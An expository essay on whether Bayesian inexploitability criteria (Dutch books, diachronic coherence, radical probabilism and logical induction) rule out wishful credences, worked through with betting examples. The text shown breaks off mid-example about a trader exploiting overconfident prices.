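# Can beliefs be wishful and still unexploitable?

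## What do inexploitable and wishful mean?

Bayesian epistemology treats belief as a matter of degree. A person's credence in rain, for example, is a number from 0 (certain that it will stay dry) to 1 (certain that it will rain). One influential family of views judges whether credences are rational by the bets that go with them. On these views, an agent's credences are acceptable so long as no bettor, or no bettor of some stated kind, can exploit the agent by trading at the odds those credences imply. Any rule of this form is an inexploitability criterion.

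Whether an inexploitability criterion excludes wishful thinking depends on the criterion and on what exactly "wishful" means. A wishful agent gives a proposition more credence the more it would like the proposition to be true. It seems obvious that the criterion should exclude such an agent, because wanting something rarely makes it true, so a cool-headed bettor ought to be able to take the agent's money.

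### Credences as prices

By convention, an agent's credence sets the price at which it will bet. An agent with credence 0.3 in rain will buy or sell a 30-cent ticket that pays one dollar if it rains and nothing otherwise. The other party chooses whether the agent buys or sells, and how many tickets.

Suppose an agent has credence 1/3 that a coin will land heads and credence 1/3 that it will not. It then considers about 33 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the coin lands heads, and the same for a ticket that pays a dollar if it doesn't. A bettor buys both tickets from the agent for about 67 cents. The agent must pay out a dollar however the coin lands, so it is certain to lose about 33 cents. A Dutch book is a set of bets like this, each fair by the agent's own credences but together certain to lose it money.

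The idea goes back to the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti. Ramsey mentioned it only in passing in his essay "Truth and Probability", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, while de Finetti identified degrees of belief with betting prices. De Finetti called credences coherent if nobody can turn them into a Dutch book. Coherent credences are exactly the ones that obey the axioms of probability: no credence falls below 0, every logical truth gets credence 1, and if two propositions exclude each other, the credence that one or the other is true is the sum of their separate credences. Anybody who breaks an axiom is open to a Dutch book, and John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman proved independently in 1955 that no finite set of bets guarantees a loss to an agent who obeys them all.

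The coin prices above broke the axioms because they added up to 2/3. Heads and not-heads cover every case, so their prices must add up to 1. A total above 1 also breaks the axioms. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an agent has credence 0.51 in a proposition and 0.51 in its negation, pays $1.02 for the two tickets, and gets $1 back either way.

A real agent can refuse to bet, or never meet a clever bettor, so the fault in its credences cannot be that it actually loses money. Ramsey and de Finetti both took incoherence to be a kind of inconsistency. On that reading, the sure loss is a symptom of the agent having put two different values on what amounts to the same thing.

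Ada and Ben have applied jointly for a research grant. Both want it badly and have seen the same evidence. Ada's credence that they will get it is 0.05 (and 0.95 that they will not), while Ben's is 0.4 (and 0.6 that they will not). Both are coherent. To see this, let p be the credence in success, and suppose a bettor buys a $1 tickets on success at price p and b $1 tickets on failure at price 1 − p, with negative numbers standing for sales. The bettor's profit is (a − b)(1 − p) if the grant comes through and −(a − b)p if it does not. These have opposite signs unless a equals b, in which case both are zero, so no package of bets makes a profit in both cases against either of them. For example, a bettor holding one more ticket on success than on failure gains 60 cents or loses 40 against Ben, and gains 95 cents or loses 5 against Ada.

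Coherence, then, governs how Ben's credences fit together but leaves open whether 0.4 was a sensible starting point. Philosophers know the general complaint well, and de Canson's *Beliefs About the Unobserved* (2020) calls it the under-demandingness objection. On the permissive view, rationality requires only coherence and certainty about one's evidence, so somebody who knew nothing about a coin could rationally have a credence of 0.99 that it will land heads. Few people accept this, and de Canson points out that even the writers most often associated with the permissive view stopped short of fully endorsing it. Ramsey thought that if one of eight people has a name beginning with A, everybody should give credence 1/8 to its being any particular one of them, unless something else seemed relevant. De Finetti allowed a comparison between past credences and actual events to influence later credences.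 De Canson herself thinks the permissive view is more attractive than its reputation suggests, at least for those who ask what an agent's means of inquiry can warrant rather than what it would be best for the agent to believe. But nobody in this debate claims that the person with credence 0.99 is vulnerable to a Dutch book.

### Radical probabilism

The bets so far test an agent's credences at a single moment, but Richard Jeffrey was interested in how credences change. Bayesians usually hold that a rational agent changes its credences only by conditioning. The agent becomes certain of what it has observed, then moves every other credence to the value it already had on the supposition that the observation was true. Jeffrey doubted that experience delivers such certainty. In an example of de Canson's, an agent comes away from an experience with credence 0.9 that it is holding a book and 0.1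 that it is not, because a demon might be deceiving it. Radical probabilism is Jeffrey's view that credences may change without conditioning on a certain observation, provided the changes are not open to a Dutch book. This condition forbids some changes but permits many others. An agent may even change its mind just by thinking further, and it need not be able to say why. Simon Huttegger has since developed an account of probabilistic learning in this tradition, for learners with much less information than Bayesians normally assume.

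### Logical induction

Coherence is hard to achieve for any agent that needs time to think. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. This claim is then a logical consequence of "1 + 1 = 2", so a coherent agent must be at least as confident of the digit as it is of the sum. A person who has not worked out the digit, and sensibly gives the claim credence 0.1, is incoherent, and a bettor who has worked it out can take that person's money.

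*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposes a test that such a person could hope to pass, which it describes as a weaker version of the ban on Dutch books. Roughly, no bettor who is also short of time should be able to exploit an agent's credences about logic and mathematics without limit.

The theory represents the agent as a market, which is a computable sequence of price lists P₁, P₂, P₃, …, one for each day. A "day" is one step of the agent's thinking. Pₙ(φ) is the price on day n of a ticket that pays a dollar if the sentence φ is true. A price of 0.75 means that the agent has credence 0.75 in φ on that day.

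The deductive process determines which tickets pay. It is a computable list of proved sentences that is finite on any day and only grows, like an official database to which mathematicians submit machine-checked proofs. In the standard example, the list on day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. A sentence is settled if the process eventually proves or refutes it, and unsettled otherwise. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, infinitely many sentences remain unsettled.

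On any given day much remains unproved, so the value of a trader's tickets is uncertain. The theory handles this with plausible worlds. A plausible world on day n is an assignment of true or false to every sentence. It must respect the logical connectives ("φ and ψ" is true exactly when φ and ψ both are) and make true everything the process has proved by day n. Until the process proves something about the 87,653rd digit of π, that digit is a 7 in some plausible worlds and not in others. In some it is even both a 7 and an 8, until the process has proved enough to rule that out.

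A trader is a strategy that places orders to buy and sell each day, based on the prices up to and including that day's. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a trader based on arithmetic and a suspicion that the market overprices Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. It buys four tickets on "1 + 1 = 2" at 90 cents, sells three on "1 + 1 ≠ 2" at 5 cents, and sells one on Goldbach's conjecture at 98 cents, for a net outlay of $2.47.

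Traders work under two restrictions. First, their orders must vary continuously with the prices, so a tiny change in price never causes a sudden jump in what they buy. This restriction is needed because some sentences refer to their own price, such as "this sentence is true exactly if its price is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and buyers profit. If the price is 50 cents or more, the sentence is false and sellers profit. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would buy or sell at every price, but a trader that moves gradually from buying to selling must reach a price at which it does neither. Second, traders must be efficiently computable, which means that a trader can work out its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n, or within some fixed power of n such as n² or n³.

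To define exploitation, let V(n, W) be the value, in the world W, of everything the trader holds after day n, counting the cash it has spent and received. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days n and all worlds W plausible on day n, are bounded below but not above. In other words, the trader's losses never exceed some fixed sum on any plausible valuation, but its gains have no such limit.

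For example, suppose a market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, a trader buys one ticket a day, and the process proves the sentence on day 10. On day 9 there is still a plausible world in which the sentence is false and all nine tickets are worthless. The trader is down $4.50 in that world, which is the most it can ever be down. From day 10 on, the sentence is true in every plausible world, so every ticket is worth a dollar. The trader is up $5 on day 10 and $500 on day 1,000, and its profit keeps growing without limit.

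A single good trade does not exploit the market. Suppose the market prices a sentence at 5 cents, a trader buys one ticket, and the process later proves the sentence. The market was badly wrong, but the trader gains only 95 cents. Any finite number of such trades also has a limited gain, so it doesn't count as exploitation either. This tolerance is unavoidable, because a market that has to quote prices before the proofs come in will sometimes quote bad ones, and some trader's strategy will always happen to take advantage. The criterion excludes mistakes that a trader can keep profiting from without limit while risking no more than a fixed amount. A trader whose possible losses also grow without limit is gambling and does not exploit the market, however large its gains are in the worlds where its bets succeed.

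A trader can also exploit a market without holding any ticket that ever pays out. Garrabrant and colleagues consider two sentences that can't be proved individually, although it can be proved that at least one of them is true. A trader buys ten tickets on one sentence at 20 cents each and ten on the other at 30 cents each, spending $5. Once the process has proved that at least one of the sentences is true, the tickets are worth at least $10 in every plausible world, even though nobody will ever learn which one is true. If the market keeps those prices, a trader who keeps buying exploits it.

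A logical inductor is a market that no efficiently computable trader exploits. This standard is weaker than coherence in some ways, because it considers only traders with limited computing time and allows the market to lose a finite amount to them. But it is stricter in one way: a trader can exploit the market without a guaranteed profit at the outset, and may risk a bounded amount to do so.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable logical inductor exists for any deductive process by constructing one. The construction relies on the traders being continuous, which ensures that for any trader there are prices at which it has no reason to trade. The algorithm combines the traders into a single "supertrader", adding more of them each day, and then searches for prices that the supertrader cannot exploit. It is far too slow to use, and they call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately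 impractical". They also note that the good properties they derive from the criterion hold only in the long run or in the limit, with poor guarantees about how soon. This limitation matters a good deal for the question of wishful belief.

### Three senses of wishful belief

Psychologists have had to define "wishful" carefully because the obvious evidence for wishful thinking has other possible explanations. Krizan and Windschitl (2009), in *Wishful Thinking about the Future*, use the term only for a causal effect, in which wanting an outcome makes a person more optimistic about it. Their earlier review, *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (2007), gives a two-part definition, that the person is overoptimistic and that this results from what she wants. One part can hold without the other, and agents whose credences change over time raise a further possibility that neither part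 covers. Here, the desirability of a proposition is how good the agent expects things to be if it is true.

An agent is wishful in the error sense if its credences in desired propositions are higher than the frequency with which those propositions turn out true. This is a failure of calibration, the match between credences and frequencies. Suppose Ben applies to a foundation that funds one application in twenty. If he makes forty applications over his career and has credence 0.4 that each will succeed, he expects sixteen grants but will probably receive about two.

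But Ben's mistake may have nothing to do with his hopes. Perhaps he read an old brochure that put the success rate at 40 percent, and would have said 0.4 about a stranger's application too. In that case he is wishful only in the error sense. Krizan and Windschitl give similar examples. People underestimate their chance of catching a disease because nobody has properly told them what makes a person vulnerable to it, and a roulette player may expect the ball to land on her slot because of a fallacy about runs of luck.

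In the dependence sense, which captures the causal idea, an agent is wishful if its credence would have been different had its desires been different and its evidence the same. The corresponding norm is to leave one's own desires out of a prediction, though *The Desirability Bias in Predictions under Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty* makes an exception for events over which the person has some control. Someone can break this norm without making any error. Suppose Clara applies for a grant with no idea how many applications the foundation funds. She is gloomy, and if she did not care about the grant, her credence that she will get it would be 0.02. Because she wants it, she settles on 0.05 instead. One application in twenty succeeds, so her credence is exactly right because she wants the grant.

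An observer can't easily establish that a belief depends on a desire. Supporters of a candidate usually expect the candidate to do well, but as Krizan and Windschitl observe, what they know about the candidate may explain both the support and the expectation. The clean method is to change the desire and hold everything else fixed. In the classic experiment, participants learn what proportion of a deck of cards is marked, then learn whether drawing a marked card will win or lose them money, and then predict whether the next card will be marked. They predict a marked card more often when it would win them money. But the effect on chance events vanishes when experimenters ask for a probability instead of a yes-or-no prediction. Krizan and Windschitl found only 30 experimental studies to review, of which seven concerned events not governed by pure chance, such as competitions and stock prices.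 All seven asked for likelihoods, and desire raised them overall, but the size of the effect varied a lot. In later experiments with trivia questions, desire had almost no effect on people's answers, except when the two possible answers seemed equally plausible.

Their explanation is that when people can only guess, they guess in the direction they like. If that is correct, wishfulness shows up more in people's guesses than in their credences, at least for games of chance. So it would be a mistake to assume that people's credences are generally wishful in the dependence sense. The philosophical question would remain even if no one had ever been wishful, because it is about what a theory of rational belief allows.

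An agent is wishful in the drift sense if its credences move predictably towards what it desires, so that its best estimate today of tomorrow's credence in some welcome proposition is higher than its credence today. David learns on Monday that he is on a shortlist from which the foundation funds two in five. He absorbs all news slowly, whether or not it is welcome. His credence that he will get the grant rises by 0.07 a day, from 0.05 on Monday to 0.40 on Saturday, where it stops. It never exceeds the success rate on the shortlist, so he makes no error in the direction of his hopes. His credences would have been the same if he had secretly wanted to lose, so they don't depend on his desires either. But anybody who knows David, including David himself, can predict on Monday that he will be more hopeful by the weekend.

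Clara's price matches the frequency of success, so a bettor who knows only that frequency gains nothing on average by trading with her. A bettor who sells Ben a ticket on each of his forty applications collects $16 and pays out about $2. This is not a Dutch book, because all forty applications might succeed and leave the bettor with a $24 loss. Only David offers a guaranteed profit. A bettor who knew his price would rise could buy a ticket from him for 5 cents on Monday, sell it back to him for 40 cents on Saturday, and keep the 35 cents whether or not the grant came through.

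## Does avoiding sure loss rule out wishful changes of mind?

The bettor who took 35 cents from David traded with him on Monday and again on Saturday. David's credences may have been coherent on each day. Skyrms points out in *Coherence* that Dutch books at a single moment do not settle how an agent should move from one coherent set of credences to the next. Philosophers have therefore looked for Dutch books that run over time, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions conditioning among the principles they have tried to defend this way. Radical probabilists accept Dutch books over time as a test but deny that they support conditioning in general. If they are right, agents have much more room to change their minds, and a wish might be one cause of such a change.

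### The assumptions Jeffrey dropped

Conditioning combines three assumptions about learning: every change in an agent's credences starts from an observation, the agent becomes certain of what it observed, and its credences conditional on the observation stay the same. Philosophers call the last assumption rigidity.

Jeffrey gave up all three but kept the axioms of probability. *Diachronic Coherence and Radical Probabilism* (Skyrms, 2006) identifies his target as the philosopher Clarence Irving Lewis, whose dictum was "No probability without certainty". In a passage that Skyrms takes as his motto in *Convergence in Radical Probabilism*, Jeffrey wanted belief to fill the role that philosophers had given to knowledge. Somebody who glances at a cloth in a dim room may become 80 percent confident that it is red without being able to name anything she is now certain of that would account for her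 confidence. She is not quite certain that it was a cloth, and she knows nothing about the signals leaving her retina.

Jeffrey's best-known alternative, now usually called Jeffrey conditioning, keeps rigidity and gives up certainty. When experience moves the agent's credence in A to some value c, its new credence in any other proposition B is

P′(B) = c · P(B given A) + (1 − c) · P(B given not-A),

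where P stands for the old credences and P′ for the new ones. Suppose an applicant's credence that she has won a fellowship is 0.9 if the envelope on the mat is thick and 0.2 if it is thin. She starts with credence 0.5 that it is thick, and so with credence 0.55 in the fellowship. Then she glimpses the envelope across a dark hall, and her credence that it is thick rises to 0.8. Her credence in the fellowship becomes 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76. If c were 1, the formula would reduce to ordinary conditioning.

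The formula uses the change in her belief about the envelope to update her belief about the fellowship, but it takes the 0.8 as given. Her calculation would be just as correct if the envelope looked thick because she wanted it to.

A Dutch book argument supports Jeffrey's formula only under a further assumption, as Skyrms shows with an argument he first gave in 1987. Suppose that the applicant will eventually pick up the envelope, and that until then she learns only about its thickness. When she picks it up, she will either be certain that it is thick and have credence 0.9 in the fellowship, or be certain that it is thin and have credence 0.2. To avoid a Dutch book, her credences in the meantime must be a weighted average of those two end points, and every such average agrees with Jeffrey's formula. But the argument no longer applies if she might also learn something else from the glimpse,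 such as whose handwriting is on the envelope. Likewise, for ordinary conditioning, no coherence argument requires an agent to condition on A unless we assume that it learns only that A is true.

Jeffrey's formula also makes the order of experiences matter. Suppose an agent has credence 0.5 in each of two propositions, A and B, and credence 0.4 that both are true. If it moves B to 0.6 and then A to 0.6, it ends up with B at about 0.62. In the opposite order, it ends up with A at about 0.62. An agent that wanted A to be true could therefore raise its credence in A slightly by attending to A first. Radical probabilists can avoid this by using virtual evidence, which describes an experience by how strongly it favours a proposition instead of by the credence it produces. An experience that favours A by 3 to 2 multiplies the odds on A by 3/2, and the order of multiplication doesn't change the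 product. This removes the advantage of choosing the order, but the agent still needs a source for the 3 to 2 ratio.

Jeffrey did not regard his own formula as compulsory either. An agent may also change its conditional credences, as people do when they think about a problem for longer. The formula by itself excludes very little. It extends to any number of alternatives, and Skyrms points out that in a finite setting every change of belief fits it if the alternatives are fine enough. The exception is a change that raises a credence from 0. Any other restriction on wishful changes has to come from the Dutch books.

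### What the bettor may know

The standard Dutch book for conditioning goes as follows. Eva has applied for a fellowship that she badly wants. Her credence that the committee will interview her is 0.5, and her credence that she will win, given an interview, is 0.4. But she is excitable, and if she gets an interview, her credence that she will win will jump to 0.6. A bettor who knows this makes two trades with her today. The bettor pays her 40 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if she wins, and they cancel this trade if there is no interview. The bettor also pays her 10 cents for a ticket that pays 20 cents if there is no interview.

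If the committee does not call, Eva and the bettor cancel the larger trade, and the bettor makes 10 cents on the smaller one. If it does call, the bettor loses 10 cents on the smaller trade but sells the fellowship ticket back to Eva at her new price of 60 cents, and still ends up 10 cents ahead overall.

This works because the bettor knew which way Eva would miss. If her credence had dropped to 0.2 after the call, the same trades would have cost the bettor 30 cents. A bettor who can foresee Eva's reaction when she cannot is like one who has already seen the coin land, and can take money from anyone, rational or not. A Dutch book exposes a fault in Eva's credences only if the bettor, who may know what those credences are, knows no more than she does about the outcome or her future credences.

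If Eva knows how she will react, the bettor may know it too, and the argument works. But it shows only that an agent must plan to condition on E if it knows in advance how it will respond to learning E, and will learn E for certain and nothing else. This is narrower than the general rule, and radical probabilists are mostly interested in agents that do not know how they will respond.

### Conservation of expected evidence

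Those agents still face a restriction that applies directly to wishful drift. Suppose Eva's credence that she will win the fellowship is 0.3 today. She will learn nothing about it overnight, but she has credence 0.8 that she will wake up hopeful, with a credence of 0.6 in winning, and credence 0.2 that she will wake up gloomy, with a credence of 0.1. Her expectation of tomorrow's credence is therefore 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.5.

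Skyrms approaches such cases through the theory of arbitrage, or profit without risk. In his example, an apple costs $1 today and an orange $3. Tomorrow an orange will cost $1 and an apple either $1 or $2. A trader sells one orange today for delivery tomorrow, buys two apples with the proceeds, and has a dollar left. Tomorrow the trader can sell one apple for enough to buy the orange owed, and eat the other apple. According to a theorem about asset prices, arbitrage exists exactly when today's prices are not a weighted combination, with no negative weights, of the price lists that are possible tomorrow.

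For a single ticket that the agent trades for cash, this means that today's credence must not be lower than every credence the agent might have tomorrow, or higher than every one. David failed this test because his credence was certain to rise. Eva passes it because 0.3 lies between 0.1 and 0.6. If this were the whole test, a wishful agent's credence could keep drifting upwards, provided that there was always some chance it would fall the next day.

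To exploit Eva, a bettor must also make bets with her about her future credences. Skyrms argues that probabilities of probabilities, which some philosophers distrust, may be less problematic than ordinary ones. We may never find out whether a proposition is true, but we will certainly find out tomorrow what the agent's credence in it is then.

Let a certificate pay tomorrow whatever Eva's price for a fellowship ticket is tomorrow. By her own expectation it is worth 50 cents today. The bettor sells her one certificate and buys one fellowship ticket. The next morning the bettor pays out on the certificate and sells the ticket back. In cents, the bettor's gains and losses are:

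| Trade | Eva wakes at 0.6 | Eva wakes at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Today: buy the fellowship ticket | −30 | −30 |
| Today: sell the certificate | +50 | +50 |
| Tomorrow: sell the ticket back | +60 | +10 |
| Tomorrow: pay out on the certificate | −60 | −10 |
| Total | +20 | +20 |

Eva loses 20 cents whatever her mood in the morning. The bettor only needs to know what she expects today, not how she will wake up. Her loss doesn't depend on whether she wins the fellowship either, because the bettor returns the ticket before the committee decides.

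If Eva expected her credence to fall, the bettor would reverse every trade. The only way to avoid the loss is for today's credence to equal today's expectation of tomorrow's credence. In symbols, for any later day m,

Pₙ(X) = Eₙ[Pₘ(X)],

where Eₙ stands for the agent's expectation on day n. This is conservation of expected evidence. Over an endless succession of days, it makes the agent's credences what mathematicians call a martingale, a sequence whose expected next value is always its present value.

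Skyrms derives the result from a stronger one, assuming that the truth about everything eventually comes out. Consider a ticket that pays a dollar if Eva's credence tomorrow that she will win the fellowship is 0.6, and a second that pays a dollar if her credence tomorrow is 0.6 and she wins. Tomorrow either both tickets will be worthless, or the first will be worth a dollar and the second 60 cents. To avoid a Dutch book, Eva must price the second ticket today at 0.6 times the price of the first. The ratio of those prices is her credence that she will win, given that her credence tomorrow is 0.6. So that conditional credence must be 0.6, and the same holds for any other value. This is the reflection principle, which Bas van Fraassen defended in "Belief and the Will" in 1984. Averaging over the possible values gives conservation of expected evidence.

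Conservation also limits Eva's reaction to the interview, even if she cannot predict it. Suppose she will know by tomorrow whether the committee has called her. A ticket that pays only if she gets both the interview and the fellowship will then be worth her credence in the fellowship if the committee has called, and nothing if it has not. Since the ticket's expected price tomorrow must also equal its price today, her average credence after a call must equal the 0.4 she now gives the fellowship on the supposition of a call. She may be unsure whether the call will take her to 0.6 or to 0.2, as long as she thinks the two equally likely.

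Avoiding sure loss therefore rules out wishful drift that the agent foresees, but it need not make the agent less wishful. Eva's 20-cent loss shows that her credence of 0.3 does not fit with her expectation of 0.5, but not which of the two is wrong. She could recognize that a night's sleep is no evidence and expect to wake at 0.3 on average. She could also raise her credence to 0.5 today and enjoy the hope at once, and nobody could make a Dutch book against her for doing so. Ben's credence of 0.4 was far too high from the beginning, but he is safe for the same reason, provided that he expects on average to stay at 0.4.

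Unforeseen wishful shifts are safe too. Suppose Ben has a credence of 0.4 that he will win a grant and expects it to stay there, but then he thinks about how delightful winning would be and his credence rises to 0.6. His credences obeyed conservation, and no bettor who knew only what he knew could have arranged a sure profit. If this happened every week, his friends would notice the pattern and could make money from it, but they would be using knowledge he lacks. Ben would learn from the pattern himself if he had given some credence to being prone to such shifts, but coherence does not require this. The test is therefore harder to pass for a wishful agent that understands itself than for one that does not.

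### Telling thought from corruption

The trades against Eva assume that she will buy the ticket back tomorrow at tomorrow's price. An agent that foresaw the loss might refuse the first trade. Patrick Maher raised this kind of objection to Dutch books over time, and Skyrms (1993), in *A Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments?*, summarises it as the claim that the agent will see the Dutch book coming. Refusing would save Eva's money. But on Ramsey and de Finetti's reading, the loss is only a symptom of valuing the same thing in two ways, and Eva would still do that if she refused to trade.

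But the two valuations conflict only if Eva regards tomorrow's credence as a fair measure of what the ticket will be worth, and sometimes she should not. Suppose she knows she is about to take a pill that will give her a credence of 0.9 that she will win but will have no effect on the committee. Under conservation of expected evidence, she would have to adopt that credence immediately. That is absurd, because she should expect the pill to make her overconfident.

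A radical probabilist can reply that agents should trust only the results of a virtuous epistemic process, meaning thinking that they regard as a way to improve their beliefs. If Eva thinks hard, her credences will continue from P₁, P₂, …, Pₙ to Pₙ₊₁, but if she takes the pill, they will jump from Pₙ to some unrelated Q. She has reason to defer to Pₙ₊₁ even before she knows what it will be, but she has no reason to defer to Q. Taking the pill is like abruptly becoming a different person. Two people may each have credences that are coherent over time without trusting each other. A sequence that starts with one person's credences and continues with the other's may then be open to a Dutch book, although neither person's own sequence was.

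But neither the axioms of probability nor the ban on Dutch books implies this distinction. The bettor's arithmetic is the same whether Eva's credence rises because she has thought or because she has swallowed something. Radical probabilists add the distinction to the theory as a sensible interpretation.

The reflection principle faces the same difficulty, which the philosopher David Christensen illustrated with cases about drugs. Imagine a woman who thinks she has just taken a drug that makes people very confident that they can fly. According to the principle, her credence that she can fly, given that she will be almost certain of it in an hour, should be almost 1, when obviously it should be close to 0. Yet if she keeps it close to 0 and goes on trading after the drug takes effect, a bettor can make a sure profit from her. Christensen concluded that a sure loss over time need not reveal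 any irrationality. He compared it with a married couple who disagree. A bettor can buy a ticket cheaply from the doubtful spouse and sell it at a higher price to the confident one, but nobody infers that married people must have the same credences.

Van Fraassen's defence was that giving an opinion is more like making a promise than reporting a fact about oneself. Saying "I promise to come, but I doubt that I will" undermines the promise, and someone who offers a considered opinion while expecting her considered opinion tomorrow to be worse undermines her opinion in a similar way. This argument is persuasive for opinions she will reach by thinking, but much less so for those caused by the drug, because she cannot commit herself in advance to whatever a drug will make her believe.

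The other main reply restricts the principle to changes the agent considers reasonable. This handles the drug and pill cases, but it weakens the argument against wishful drift. If Eva sees her overnight hopefulness as something like intoxication, she may keep her credence at 0.3 while expecting to wake at 0.5, and the possible loss of 20 cents does not count against her credence today. If she sees it as intuition, she should move to 0.5 now. Radical probabilism by itself does not determine which view she should take, so an agent with a loose enough idea of good thinking could trust its wishes and remain coherent.

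Critics of the idea of a virtuous process make the related complaint that it leaves a free parameter in the theory. An agent that wants to check its future thinking for Dutch books must first be able to say which future states count as its thinking. Logical induction defines the process more precisely, as a mathematical sequence of prices. A logical inductor comes to trust later prices in that sequence. It does not automatically trust whatever the computer running it will output tomorrow, since a cosmic ray might have corrupted that output. Nor does it automatically trust another inductor's prices, least of all on unsettled sentences.

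Even a logical inductor doesn't trust its own later prices as fully as the reflection principle requires. The earlier example of a sentence that is true exactly if its own price on some later day is below 50 cents shows why. Given that the price that day will be 40 cents, the sentence is true, so the agent's credence in it should be 1, but the reflection principle requires 0.4. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore use a slightly weaker condition.

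### Must a coherent agent settle down?

Some defenders of radical probabilism claim that it requires more than conservation of expected evidence. They say an agent's credence in each proposition must also converge to some value, and its credences must become calibrated in the long run. An agent that swung between optimism and pessimism forever would then be irrational, even if each change looked sensible.

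The simple argument for convergence is that if Eva's credence kept moving between 0.3 and 0.5, a bettor could repeatedly buy a ticket at 30 cents and sell it at 50. The profit is certain only for somebody who knows that the swings will continue. If Eva's credence stayed at 0.3 after the bettor's latest purchase and the committee then rejected her, the bettor would lose the 30 cents. If the swings continue, the bettor exploits her by the standard of logical induction, but does not make a Dutch book against her. A bettor who profits from bad calibration also has to risk money.

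Critics have therefore objected that these arguments depend on logical induction. Otherwise, the arguments must assume that the agent knows it will never settle down, and would then apply equally to an agent that updates by conditioning. It is also unclear how a theory that only drops some of the usual Bayesian assumptions could guarantee more than the usual theory does. Defenders concede that radical probabilism is only "mostly" a generalisation of the usual theory, and that the simple argument for convergence depends on logical induction, but they can point to a different proof of convergence.

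That proof starts from the fact that coherent credences form a martingale. If the agent can accept a countable infinity of bets, a standard theorem about martingales applies, and Skyrms sums up the result as "Coherence entails convergence". He credits Zabell's *It All Adds Up* with recovering a version for agents that accept only finitely many bets at a time.

Convergence in this sense means convergence with probability 1 according to the agent's own credences, and an agent that conditions also converges in this sense. Its credences can still swing forever in a world that it has ruled out. Suppose an agent is certain that a coin lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, and gives each hypothesis credence 1/2, but the coin is fair. Each head doubles the odds on the hypothesis that favours heads, and each tail halves them. With a fair coin, the numbers of heads and tails become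 equal infinitely often. Each time they do, the agent's credence returns to 1/2, and the next toss moves it to 1/3 or 2/3, so it never converges. This doesn't violate the theorem, because the agent gave credence 0 to the numbers becoming equal infinitely often.

Even the stronger guarantee in logical induction would not determine where a wishful believer's credence settles. Eva's credence could stop swinging and stay at 0.5, and the bettor who had been profiting from her changes of mind could no longer do so.

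## Which wishful beliefs must a logical inductor give up?

A bettor who can no longer profit from Eva's changes of mind can still wait for the committee to decide. But the committee decides only once, and Eva can lose at most a dollar by holding a single ticket until then. An agent that thinks about mathematics forever, by contrast, keeps getting answers from the deductive process. If the agent is too hopeful about one question after another, a trader may be able to profit without limit.

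### Hopes about a single sentence

Convergence is the simplest theorem that Garrabrant and colleagues derive from their criterion. For every sentence φ, a logical inductor's prices P₁(φ), P₂(φ), P₃(φ), … approach a single limit, written P∞(φ). The trader that enforces this buys low and sells high, as Eva's bettor did, but never holds more than one ticket. If it bought ten tickets before the first rise in price, a hundred before the second and a thousand before the third, it would profit every time but stand to lose more and more in between. Convergence rules out an agent whose hope for a conjecture rises and falls by some fixed amount forever.

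The limiting prices, P∞, are also coherent. They obey the axioms of probability, giving 1 to every sentence that the deductive process proves and 0 to every sentence that it refutes. Suppose an agent wants a conjecture to be true, and its price for the conjecture settles at 0.2 even though the process has refuted it. A trader can then exploit the agent by selling it one worthless ticket a day. A logical inductor must therefore give up any wishful belief that the process has refuted. If the process neither proves nor refutes a sentence, coherence requires only that the sentence's limiting price fit with the other limits. A further theorem, non-dogmatism, keeps that price strictly between 0 and 1.

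These two theorems are weak constraints. An agent could satisfy both by pricing every welcome sentence at 0.99 until the day it was refuted.

### Hopes that follow a pattern

Provability induction rules out that option when all the hopes on a list are false. Let φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … be an efficiently computable list of sentences, and let Pₙ(φₙ) be the price of the nth sentence on the nth day. Pₙ(φₙ) tends to 1 if the process eventually proves every sentence on the list, and to 0 if it eventually refutes every one.

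For example, suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although no proof covers all inputs at once. An agent would win a prize if the program ever output a 3. The process can refute "the program outputs 3 on input n" by running the program, but this may take vastly longer than n days. Even so, the agent's price for the nth sentence on day n must tend to 0 as n grows. Otherwise a trader could sell a ticket when the price was above 5 cents, say, wait for the refutation, and then repeat this with a later sentence. It would gain at least 5 cents each time and never have more than one ticket outstanding.

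Suppose instead that the agent merely prefers a 2 to a 0 or a 1. Exactly one of the three outputs will occur, and Garrabrant and colleagues show that in such cases the prices must add up to 1 in the limit. If the agent raises its price for a 2 from 1/3 to 1/2, it must lower the other two prices by a total of 1/6. A similar result holds for any linear inequality between the truth values of sentences, as long as an efficient program can list the instances. For example, if a 2 always causes the program to delete a file the agent wants to keep, the price of a 2 cannot stay above the price of the deletion by any fixed margin.

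Garrabrant and colleagues also prove a theorem about drift, which they call preemptive learning. Suppose that for every sentence on an efficiently computable list, the price falls to 0.5 or lower on some day after the agent first considers it. Then the agent's initial price, Pₙ(φₙ), cannot keep exceeding 0.5 by a fixed margin. An agent that gave each new hope a credence of 0.7, then lowered it to 0.5 within a month, would have to learn to start lower. The theorem also applies to prices that rise. David's credence rose from 0.05 to 0.40 in a week. If he did this with every sentence on such a list, he would have to learn to start at about 0.40.

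### A trader that sells hope

The usual case is that some wishes come true and others do not, and nobody can tell in advance which. Suppose an agent wins a prize whenever a coin lands heads. Every day it prices heads at 0.7, the coin lands heads half the time, and the process announces the result the next day. (A coin toss is not a mathematical fact, but Garrabrant and colleagues note that one can build a logical inductor that receives a random bit each day.)

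A trader starts with $1 and, on each toss, sells a tenth of a ticket for every dollar it has. It receives 70 cents per ticket and pays out a dollar if the coin lands heads. Heads costs it 30 cents per ticket and multiplies its wealth by 1 − 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.97, while tails multiplies it by 1 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 1.07. One head and one tail, in either order, multiply its wealth by 0.97 × 1.07 = 1.0379. After 100 tosses, half of them heads, the trader has 1.0379⁵⁰ dollars, or about $6.42. After 1,000 tosses, again half heads, it has about $120 million.

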